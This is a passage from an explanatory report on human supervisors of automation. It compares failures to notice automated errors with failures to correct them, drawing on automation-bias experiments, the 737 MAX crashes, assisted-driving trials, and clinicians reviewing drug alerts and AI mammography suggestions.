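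People's past experience with automation seems to matter as much as its failure rate. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, note that operators sometimes rely too heavily on automation because it has worked for a long time before its first failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures affected people's trust in an aid and their checking of it more than a run of correct results did. They also describe earlier experiments in which people who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked.

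These results suggest that a planted failure during training might reduce misses. They don't establish how long the benefit would last if the real system then worked perfectly for a year.

### Looking without seeing

Some people look at the evidence and still follow a wrong output. Manzey and colleagues studied this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, a master alarm goes off and an automated aid proposes a diagnosis. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which shows its values for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four of these readings are enough to tell whether the diagnosis is right.

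This design separates noticing a fault in the plant, which the alarm makes easy, from noticing that the aid's diagnosis is wrong. In the earlier experiments with this task, 21% to 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis, depending on the study. Most of them had not checked it properly. Only a minority of the participants who had looked at all the necessary readings acted on a wrong diagnosis.

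That minority is important for the comparison between detection and correction. From their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues conclude that a commission error can arise in three ways:

- **Incomplete checking:** the operator never opens a reading that contradicts the aid.
- **Inattentive processing:** the operator opens the reading but does not take in what it shows.
- **Discounting:** the operator takes in the contradiction and trusts the aid anyway.

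The first two are failures to detect the error, while discounting is closer to a failure to correct it. Skitka's 65% commission rate may include both kinds of failure, because her main experiment recorded which button students pressed but not whether they had seen the gauge that contradicted the aid.

Merritt and colleagues cite two attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. Neither worked, so people can apparently have the gauges in view without attending to them. According to Somon and colleagues, a brain response linked to processing information is weaker when people watch a machine make an error than when they watch a person make one. They connect this with complacency, but also with social factors such as empathy, which would be a different explanation for the weaker response.

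### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a miss does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks should look at a reliable system only occasionally, and even with the best possible schedule will still miss any fault that comes and goes between two looks. To call someone complacent, researchers would have to show that the person looked less often than the task warranted.

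The 1992 experiment allows a rough version of that calculation. A fault the software missed stayed on the screen for at most ten seconds. Two such faults take up 20 seconds of a ten-minute block, so a glance at a random moment has at most a 1-in-30 chance of finding one. With seven faults, the chance is about 1 in 9. Each glance also takes the eyes off the target and the fuel. Looking is worthwhile only if:

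chance that a glance finds a fault × cost of missing the fault > cost of the glance

Monitoring the more reliable software is worthwhile only if missing a fault is worse for the participant than making 30 glances. For the less reliable software, the threshold is about 9 glances. If missing a fault were as bad as making 15 glances, a sensible participant would monitor the less reliable software but ignore the more reliable software entirely and miss all its failures.

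Moray's point holds logically, and Merritt and colleagues accept that shifting attention away from a very reliable aid may be rational. They also mention a proposal to define complacency by comparing people's rate of checking to an optimal rate, so that researchers don't have to infer it from misses.

The results fit the rational account less well. If participants had been weighing the effort of looking against the benefit, those with the less reliable software would have had more reason to look, yet the researchers found no significant difference in detection. The subgroups were small, so they could have missed a moderate difference. The variable group's results are even harder to reconcile with this account. Its software missed 4.5 faults per block on average, the same as in the constant group as a whole, but its members detected far more of them with no measurable loss on the other tasks.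 The constant group could apparently have looked more often without doing much worse on those tasks.

A defender of the rational account can reply that glances are more useful when reliability keeps changing, because each one also shows how the software is currently behaving. The gauge experiments cannot show whether this is right without a record of where people looked.

The life-support task measures checking more directly, because researchers can log every reading a participant opens and compare it with the readings needed to verify the diagnosis. They can then identify poor checking even when the aid is right. This avoids the problem of inferring complacency from errors, although skipping a check may still be sensible if the aid is nearly always right and checking takes time from other work.

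The dispute over whether people miss faults because they are careless or because they have sensibly decided to look elsewhere does not change the miss rate, but it matters for the remedy. If people are already dividing their attention well, telling them to be more vigilant will achieve little, and they need less other work or an alarm instead.

### When correction is a single key press

These experiments are good tests of whether people notice a problem because correcting it is almost trivial. In the gauge task, a participant who saw the pointer move only had to press one of four keys. Participants did not have to work out a cause, decide whether to shut anything down or call anyone. We therefore cannot infer from these results how often the same people would have failed at a harder repair.

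Some experiments leave out correction. Somon and colleagues' 18 participants clicked "Correct" or "Error", but their answers did not affect the aircraft. In another experiment in the 1992 report, the researchers disabled the controls for whichever task they had automated and later asked participants which oddities they had noticed. Participants reported 50% of the slow drifts in tracking, 40% of the delayed reactions to gauge faults and 25% of the late pump changes. These figures probably understate how often people notice such oddities, because participants had to remember each one until the end of the block and the researchers discouraged them from looking for it.

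Skitka's experiment offers indirect evidence about correction, which she did not set out to measure. She counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing one of the six unannounced events, but she counted only correct responses to the 88 ordinary events. The unaided students failed to notice 3% of the six events and failed to respond correctly to 18% of the 88.

If they also noticed 97% of the ordinary events, they noticed about 85 and responded correctly to about 72. That gives a correction failure rate of roughly 16%, five times the miss rate. The ordinary events included a larger share of single-gauge faults, which may have been harder to notice. But even if all the misses among the six events were on single gauges, the same calculation gives a correction failure rate of about 14% and a miss rate of about 5%. These are rough estimates, because some of the failures may have been late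 presses rather than wrong ones. Still, when people watched the gauges themselves, they seem to have failed more often at choosing the right button than at noticing that they had to press one.

This order reversed when the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed 41% of those events, so missing the event would have been the more common failure even if they had pressed the wrong button as often as the unaided students did.

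People can be much better at correcting errors when they already know the right answer. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt in which people had to choose quickly among ten responses and corrected all their own errors without being told they had made any. The Korean control-room crews, by contrast, left 66% of their errors uncorrected. Rabbitt's participants knew which response they had meant to give, but an operator who has misjudged a trend has no correct answer in mind to compare the result with.

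Manzey and colleagues' life-support task comes closest to testing both steps. After an alarm, the operator has to identify which of nine malfunctions has occurred, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. Ordering the wrong repair leaves the fault in place. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students did this either unaided or with one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student approved it.

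All three aids improved performance while they worked. Automation bias appeared with each aid, regardless of how much it did. With the most automated aid, however, people had difficulty returning to manual work after it failed. Handing over more of the repair therefore seems to have made people worse at doing it themselves but no worse at questioning the diagnosis.

Earlier results do not all agree. Manzey and colleagues cite Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), who found that wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended a specific best decision. They also cite Lorenz and colleagues (2002), who used a similar life-support task and found that people with the most automated aid performed better manually after it failed completely. Those people had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, but they also had a fixed interval in which to veto its actions, so the extra time may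 explain the difference.

Pooling experiments can show which step people fail at more often only if the original researchers scored detection and correction separately. Onnasch and Wickens's meta-analysis covers 18 experiments, and one of its outcomes is performance when the automation fails. But people can do poorly on that measure by failing at either step, as in the Halden comparison.

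## Pilots and drivers who noticed the fault and still failed

In most of the laboratory tasks, a person who noticed a fault only had to press the right key. Pilots and drivers may have to find the right procedure among several, hold a heavy control for minutes or avoid an obstacle within seconds. In some of the best-documented failures in aircraft and cars, the pilot or driver could see or feel that something was wrong. These cases are the strongest evidence against the idea that supervisors fail more often at noticing faults than at correcting them.

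### How MCAS acted on a false reading

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. To counter the engines' effect, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

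The US National Transportation Safety Board's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, describes the original design of MCAS. The system worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted, and a high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

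To stop it permanently, the pilots had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor. This also disabled their own electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

### Two Lion Air crews with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, Lion Air flight 043, a 737 MAX, flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. Its left sensor, a newly fitted replacement, was misaligned and read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued for the whole flight. His airspeed and altitude displays also showed lower values than the first officer's.

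Once the flaps were up, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew reversed this with electric trim, and had to do so several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta with manual trim and landed safely.

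The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. They had the same false reading and shaking column. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, so the crew clearly doubted their displays. They reversed the first two MCAS movements, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again and moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few movements fully, and those only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

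Both crews noticed the abnormal behaviour and reacted with the right control, but only the crew of flight 043 worked out what the automation was doing and how to stop it. On flight 610, MCAS was still moving the stabiliser at the end, so the crew had not disconnected the motor. They had extended the flaps, which was another remedy, but then retracted them, presumably because they did not know that the flaps were helping.

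Flight 043's crew had some advantages. They knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, and FlightGlobal's *Ill-fated 737 Max crew left unaware of prior flight* quotes the Indonesian accident investigator, KNKT, as saying this "may have helped". A third pilot, off duty but qualified on the 737 MAX, was also in the cockpit. KNKT confirmed his presence but declined to discuss his part in saving the aircraft, according to The Jakarta Post's *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (2019). Unnamed sources told the media that he advised the crew to cut the power. If they were right, the diagnosis came from the one pilot who had no other tasks. Similarly, colleagues started most of the recoveries in the older Korean control rooms.

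The captain briefly returned the switches to normal. Whatever his reason, this may also have helped by showing that the problem stopped when the motor was off and came back when it was on.

Even this crew corrected the fault for only one flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a light for a pressure difference in the control system. The NTSB does not list the automatic trimming or the cutout switches among what he reported. The crew of flight 610 took over the aircraft with the fault still in it, without knowing what had happened the evening before. The symptom had been treated but not its cause, as at Buncefield, where supervisors kept freeing a gauge that stuck.

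### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an addition to the 737 MAX flight manual. The new text described what a false angle-of-attack reading could do and instructed pilots to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX leaving Addis Ababa.

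*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), reconstructs the flight from the aircraft's recorders. It gives the stabiliser's position in units, where 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 5:38:44 | The left sensor starts to give false readings and the captain's column shakes | About 5.6 |
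| 5:39:01 | The captain asks what is going on | About 5.6 |
| 5:40:00 | MCAS lowers the nose for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 5:40:22 | MCAS acts again, and the captain reverses it | 2.3 afterwards |
| 5:40:38 | The crew switch off the stabiliser motor | 2.3 |
| 5:41:56 | The first officer says that manual trim is not working | About 2.3 |
| By 5:43:11 | The crew have switched the motor back on | 2.3 |
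| 5:43:21 | MCAS acts for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 5:43:44 | The recordings end | |

Two seconds after MCAS first acted, the captain said they were having flight control problems. The first officer twice suggested the cutout switches, and the captain told him to go ahead. They had chosen the right remedy 38 seconds after the first stabiliser movement. The switches worked as designed, and the stabiliser did not move when MCAS issued another command five seconds later.

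It stayed in a position that pushed the nose down, because the captain had reversed the latest movement but not the one before it. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots had to pull on their columns with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) to hold the nose up. The nose rose when they both pulled and sank when only one did, yet the first officer also had to talk to air traffic control and try to turn the trim wheel. He gave up on the wheel after a few seconds.

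By then the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, and the force of the air on the tail probably made the wheel very hard to turn. Both pilots had noticed the speed and called it out, but according to EAIB, the engines' reference setting stayed at about 94%, the takeoff level, for most of the flight.

Late in the flight, the captain asked the first officer to check an earlier caution light, and then named the "left alpha vane". That sensor was triggering MCAS, but nothing in EAIB's account of the next few seconds suggests that the pilots realized this. The captain said that the pitch was not enough, and then said "put them up". A click followed that sounded like the cutout switches going back to normal.

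The pilots now had electric trim again but used it only for two brief inputs. Five seconds after the second, MCAS moved the stabiliser further down, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. All 157 people on board died.

A rough calculation suggests that the crew were close to recovering. MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 units in its first nine seconds, so it probably moved it about 1.9 units when it next acted, for seven seconds. The captain reversed this by trimming for nine seconds. At that rate, another 11 seconds of trimming would have brought the stabiliser from 2.3 back to 4.6 units. MCAS could not have interrupted him, because it waited until five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. If the crew had then switched off the motor, the aircraft would have been roughly balanced.

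### Which step failed on each flight

| Flight | Detection | Diagnosis | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043 | Succeeded | Succeeded after several MCAS movements | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Lion Air 610 | Succeeded | **Failed:** the crew did not identify how to stop the trimming | They kept countering each movement | Succeeded more than 20 times, then **failed** |
| Ethiopian 302 | Succeeded | Succeeded within 38 seconds | Succeeded at first, then **failed** when they restored the motor | **Failed:** they left the stabiliser nose-down and could not turn the wheel |

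The crew of flight 610 failed mainly at diagnosis, since their only partly countering the trim motor at the end would not have mattered if they had disconnected it. On flight 302, the crew failed first at execution. They decided to reconnect the motor after pulling on the control column for two and a half minutes, to get back the only trim that had worked.

The wrong output that brought down both aircraft was the nose-down command, and both crews noticed it within seconds. They may have missed that the sensor was wrong. The Ethiopian captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, which took its data from the faulty side, and this suggests that he did not yet distrust his own instruments. But working out that the sensor had caused the command is part of diagnosis, rather than detection.

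EAIB's official report attributed the Ethiopian crash to repeated MCAS inputs and described the activation as unrecoverable. The NTSB contested the report two days after its release, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. If no competent crew could have recovered, the crash is evidence about the aircraft much more than about the pilots. "Unrecoverable" is easier to accept for the last 23 seconds than for the moment when the captain stopped trimming. But the advice to stay on the switch for 11 more seconds comes from studying a chart of the flight, and the captain was dealing with a shaking column and a ground warning.

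Indonesian investigators (KNKT) found that shortcomings in design and certification, maintenance problems and pilot errors all contributed to the Lion Air crash, according to Creedy (2019) in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

Investigators examined these three flights because two of them crashed, so the flights cannot be used to estimate how often crews fail to correct a fault. The comparison does show that noticing the fault did not always prevent a crash, and that crews with the same cues could reach opposite outcomes.

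### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots who noticed the fault would correct it. It expected them to recognise an unwanted movement readily, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away any heavy forces, and follow memorised procedures. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to class an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

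Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavier, but they did not experience the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that a failed sensor would also have caused. The real crews had to pick out the stabiliser fault from several others.

On all three flights, including the one that landed, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. The NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between those assumptions and the experience of crews who faced multiple alarms at once. He added that the board had not analysed the pilots' actions, so its findings are not a verdict on how well the crews performed.

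The warnings made it easy to notice that something was wrong but harder to work out what. The NTSB compares the crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when blocked speed probes set off a series of failure messages. French investigators concluded that these did not allow the crew to diagnose the problem quickly or connect the messages with the right procedure. The crews in these cockpits could take in each warning and still not know which procedure came first. At Milford Haven, so many alarms went off that they hid the important one.

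The NTSB recommended that aircraft systems tell pilots which action has priority. It also cited a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which found no available method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular aircraft design. By then, nuclear analysts had been estimating probabilities of human error for almost three decades.

### When the automation acts again

In the formula for combining the two failure rates, each fault needs correcting once. MCAS needed correcting again every few seconds. If a pilot has a 1% chance of failing to counter one movement, the chance of at least one failure in 20 movements is:

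1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> = 0.18, or 18%

With a 5% chance of failure on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure rises to 64%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is probably too optimistic, because a tired or distracted pilot gets worse as the flight goes on. One incomplete response may not cause a crash, but it makes the next one harder because the nose is already lower and the control column is heavier.

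Switching off the automation can remove the means of repairing its effects. The Ethiopian crew lost their electric trim when they disabled MCAS. ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, describes a similar problem after the trim ran away on a Pilatus PC-12, a small turboprop. The pilot did not recognise favourable signs partway through the emergency procedure and completed the remaining items, which disabled the alternate trim system. He could no longer adjust the pitch, and the serious control difficulties lasted longer. ATSB also found that the trim interrupt switch was close to a similar switch for the flaps, which increased the risk of choosing the wrong one.

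In both aircraft, a correct action at the wrong moment left the pilot in a worse position. Pressing stop on a drifting stabiliser leaves it wherever it has drifted to. A stop control is therefore safest when stopping also returns the system to a harmless state, or when the person still has a practical way to get it there.

Boeing responded by changing MCAS rather than relying on pilots to react better. The revised software turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once on a false reading, and never makes a movement too large for pilots to counter by pulling on the column. The first change prevents most wrong outputs of this kind. The other two make correction easier, since the crew have only one movement to counter and can use the control already in their hands.

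### Drivers who were looking at the obstacle

Drivers who supervise assisted driving have a simpler correction to make, since they already know how to brake and steer, but they may have much less time to make it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a very reliable system leaves a driver to deal with an obstacle.

In three experiments on a test track, 106 people supervised a car that largely drove itself. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Their car would hit the object unless they intervened.

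The researchers had tried to keep drivers alert. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a presentation by one of the co-authors, covers 76 of the drivers, of whom 21 (28%) hit the object. All 21 were looking at the object when they hit it. With a sample of this size, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

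Victor and colleagues explain the crashes as an "expectation mismatch". The drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, so they did not understand they had to act. The researchers conclude that engagement depends partly on understanding, and that watching the road and holding the wheel do not guarantee it. They recommend designing automation so that it does not depend on the driver, or so that drivers cannot mistake it for more than assistance.

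Under the definitions used here, many of the 21 crashes are failures of detection rather than correction, even though the drivers had noticed the obstacle. The wrong output was the car's failure to respond to the obstacle, and a driver who still expects the car to brake has not noticed that failure. These drivers resemble the life-support operators who opened the right reading but did not take in what it meant.

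Drivers who wait to see whether the car will brake can also run out of time to correct it. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, and an obstacle appears 80 metres ahead. Once the driver decides to brake, the car travels 20 metres during a one-second reaction and about 29 more under hard braking. The driver must therefore decide within about a second and a half, before the car has done anything visibly wrong. A driver who waits two seconds for the car to act will hit the obstacle at roughly 40 km/h, even with the same reaction time and hard braking.

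This is an unusual silent failure, since the only sign of it is that something does not happen. Whether a driver takes over in time depends on whether they can predict the failure. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, compared failures that drivers could predict with ones they could not, such as a mechanical fault or a software error. The 16 participants were trained to recognise the predictable kind. They changed where they looked before a predictable failure, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for an unpredictable one.

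The sample was small, and the drivers relied on their own knowledge of the system for warning rather than on an alarm. Still, the result fits Victor and colleagues' account. People who know what the car cannot handle can prepare before it fails, whereas people who are only told to watch the road discover the limit when they reach it.

Reversing the roles would avoid the problem. De Winter and co-authors argue that humans are probably inadequate supervisors for today's driving automation. In a simulator experiment with 91 people, they compared supervised automation with a design in which the person drives and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. Drivers in this design are already responsible for braking, so they don't have to notice a fault in the automation first.

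### What airline crews fail to catch

A shaking control column warned the MAX crews that something was wrong. Most errors on an ordinary flight come with no such warning, and airlines rely on checklists and on pilots monitoring each other to find them. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) examines why these defences sometimes fail.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Designing a better error trap* (2010) describes a study in which observers watched 60 flights by three airlines from two countries. They recorded departures from correct procedure in controlling the aircraft, navigating, communicating and planning, and noted whether the crew identified and corrected each one. Because these were routine flights, the sample includes the successes that accident files leave out. The observers concluded that checklists and monitoring are less effective than people generally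 assume.

*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports on 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In 5 of them (19%), the crew forgot a task that was critical to the flight and the checklist did not reveal the omission.

They also describe the crash of an MD-82 on takeoff from Madrid in August 2008. The flaps were not in the takeoff position, and the warning for this did not sound. Accidents in the United States in 1987 and 1988 had also involved unset flaps and a failed warning system.

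These takeoff accidents are almost the opposite of the MAX crashes. The crews failed to notice that they had not set the flaps, a routine action that any airline pilot can carry out and that they had time for before the takeoff roll. The Ethiopian pilots noticed the fault in their plane within seconds, but correcting it required strength, timing and an understanding that the cutout switches would not undo the trim already applied.

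Like the Korean counts, Dismukes and Berman's observations mostly concern the crew's own errors and do not separate errors the crew never noticed from errors they noticed but did not correct. For example, a pilot might see a small departure from the planned speed and reasonably decide that it does not matter.

In August 2005, a Helios Airways 737 climbed out of Larnaca, Cyprus, with its cabin unpressurised. A warning sounded, but the crew did not correct the fault, and the automation kept the aircraft on its programmed route until the fuel ran out over Greece. The Flight Safety Foundation describes how a crew can hear a horn that they know from ground tests as the takeoff warning, forget that it also signals a loss of cabin pressure, and then lose consciousness for lack of oxygen. If the Helios crew went wrong in this way, they noticed the horn and failed at diagnosis, although the accident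 often serves as an example of poor monitoring.

### Which flying skills fade

Automation may also weaken pilots' ability to correct faults over the years, because those who seldom fly by hand get little practice for when it fails. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills suffer by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with progressively less automation.

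With the autopilot off, the pilots still had the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. With the flight director off too, they had to work out their course from the raw instrument readings. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers measured the percentage of tasks in which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

The skills that people worry about most held up best. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work", and that problems with it worried the team more.

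Slides from NASA extend the point to emergencies. They describe hand-eye skills as lasting once learned well, but recalling procedures and reasoning through steps as needing regular practice. They cite the crew of Asiana flight 214, which crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013, as an example of failing to make sense of the situation in time.

This pattern is hard to classify as a failure of either noticing or correcting. Scanning, which is part of noticing, held up, and so did hand control, which is part of execution. The weakness was in the thinking between them, which is also where the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA model puts the highest failure rates for scenarios that crews have trained for. A pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position may diagnose a fault wrongly, or may not notice that the automation is flying the wrong route, however well he reads the dials.

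Sixteen pilots are too few to establish how fast each skill fades, and flying by hand in a planned simulator session is easier than taking over unexpectedly. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stay mentally engaged while the automation flies may keep more of their cognitive skills. If so, an airline could preserve some of those skills without asking crews to switch the automation off, for example by having them predict the next turn before the display shows it.

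Neither ordinary flying nor practice at hand-flying would have prepared the Ethiopian crew to turn a heavily loaded trim wheel while both pilots were needed to hold up the nose. The captain had more than 8,000 hours of flying experience but only 103 on the MAX, and his training in how it differed from the older 737 was computer-based. The first officer, who suggested the cutout switches, had 361 hours in total.

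## Clinicians reviewing automated advice

Hospital software can warn about dangerous prescriptions, mark suspicious areas on scans and, more recently, suggest diagnoses. A doctor who disagrees can usually reject the advice in seconds by clicking a button or typing a sentence, whereas the Ethiopian pilots needed physical strength to correct their aircraft's automation. Failures of execution should therefore be rare among doctors.

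If a clinician still lets wrong advice stand, there are three likely explanations, as in the life-support experiments: the clinician did not check the advice, checked it but missed the error, or saw the error and deferred to the computer. Only deferring is a failure of correction. The final decision is the same in all three cases, so researchers need some other record to tell them apart.

### Prescribing with correct, wrong and no alerts

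An older experiment with simple drug alerts is still one of the most informative because it included a group of cases with no automated advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student used a simulated system to prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients. One medicine on each patient's list was clearly unsafe for that patient.

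In a third of the cases, the system gave a correct alert about the unsafe medicine. In another third, it gave no alert about that medicine and a false alert about a safe one. In the rest, the researchers switched the alerts off and told the students so. A student who saw an alert could remove the medicine or type a reason and prescribe it anyway. The system included a drug reference with the information needed to spot each error, and the researchers told students to "always double check" against it.

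| | Correct alerts | No alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine | 28 of 338 (8.3%) | 159 of 324 (49.1%) | 277 of 356 (77.8%) |
| Withheld a safe medicine | 18 of 338 (5.3%) | 24 of 324 (7.4%) | 229 of 356 (64.3%) |

(The totals fall short of 360 because the researchers left out cases in which a planned interruption never happened.)

Correct alerts helped a great deal, but students who got wrong alerts did much worse than students who got none. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines did not clearly change this.

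The table also allows a rough comparison of the two steps. A correct alert tells the student about the fault, so the 8.3% who prescribed the medicine anyway give an estimate of the correction failure rate, *c*. If students who noticed an unsafe medicine without an alert also let it through 8.3% of the time, the formula for combining the two rates gives, for the cases with wrong alerts:

*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.083 = 0.778, so *m* = 0.76

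By this estimate, students missed 76% of the unsafe medicines for which the system gave no alert, and failed to correct 8% of those they noticed. The real correction failure rate, *c*, was probably higher, because an alert also explains what is wrong, which leaves students much less to diagnose. But *c* would have to exceed 53% before students failed at correction more often than at detection.

Even with such simple controls, students also made 314 execution errors, mostly in transcribing orders, or about one for every 13 medicines they prescribed. But these errors don't show that anyone tried to reject an alert and failed.

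### Who looked up the medicine

The prescribing system also logged which drug reference pages each student opened. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these logs to see whether students had checked the medicine in question. They excluded the cases with interruptions. The counts below are for the cases with wrong alerts.

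| | Unsafe medicine, no alert | Safe medicine, false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open the relevant page, and erred | 168 | 96 |
| Opened the relevant page, and erred | 17 | 51 |
| Made the right decision | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 240 | 227 |

Students who had not opened the relevant page accounted for 91% of the unsafe medicines that got through and 65% of the safe medicines that students wrongly withheld. Students opened the page for about half of the false alerts but only 15% of the errors that came with no alert, possibly because a false alert draws attention to a particular medicine.

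The students who opened the right page and still erred are harder to classify. Some may have looked at the page without taking it in, and others may have understood it and trusted the alert anyway. The log data can't distinguish these two groups, but they do put an upper limit on how common deferring was. If all of these students understood the page and deferred, and everyone who erred without opening it had noticed nothing, then the miss rate for the unannounced errors is 70% (168 of 240) and the correction failure rate is 24% (17 of the remaining 72). For the false alerts, the rates are 42% and 39%. If some of the students who opened the page didn't take it in, the miss rates would be higher and the correction failure rates lower.

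So noticing was clearly the weaker step when the system gave no warning. For false alerts, the two steps could have been about equally weak, although the reading times suggest inattention. Students who wrongly accepted a false alert spent about 24% of their time in the drug reference, compared with 30% for those who rejected it.

Less checking explains only part of the harm from wrong alerts. Without alerts, students opened the page for the unsafe medicine in 47% of cases and missed 47% of the errors. With wrong alerts, they opened it in 15% of cases and missed 77%. If students given wrong alerts had opened the page in 47% of cases, but had still erred at the same rates when they opened it and when they didn't, they would have missed about 65%. Less checking therefore accounts for about 12 of the 30 percentage points. The rest came from higher error rates both when students opened the page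 and when they didn't, perhaps because students who relied on the alerts also thought less carefully about the patient's history.

### Radiologists and a suggested category

Medical students have little experience to weigh against a computer's advice, but Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

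| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made little difference to their accuracy when the suggestions were right, but a large difference when they were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

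These figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and began with a run of correct suggestions to establish its credibility. Clinicians might soon stop trusting a real product that gave a wrong category for 12 of every 40 images.

Diagnostic Imaging also reports the limitation that the experiment did not include readings without AI. The gap between the two columns therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, and the radiologists' ratings can't be used to separate them. The prescribing experiment allows that separation because it included a condition with no alerts. The share of unsafe medicines that got through was 70 percentage points higher with wrong alerts than with correct ones, but only 29 points higher than with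 no alerts.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

A newer experiment used a commercial AI system and did include unaided readings. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked 10 readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to interpret 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they interpreted the same images with marks on the areas the AI had scored as suspicious. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was wrong unusually often. It missed 14 cancers and marked 14 normal mammograms.

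Readers working unaided detected a median of 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed. Six weeks later, the same readers detected a median of 39% of them when using the AI.

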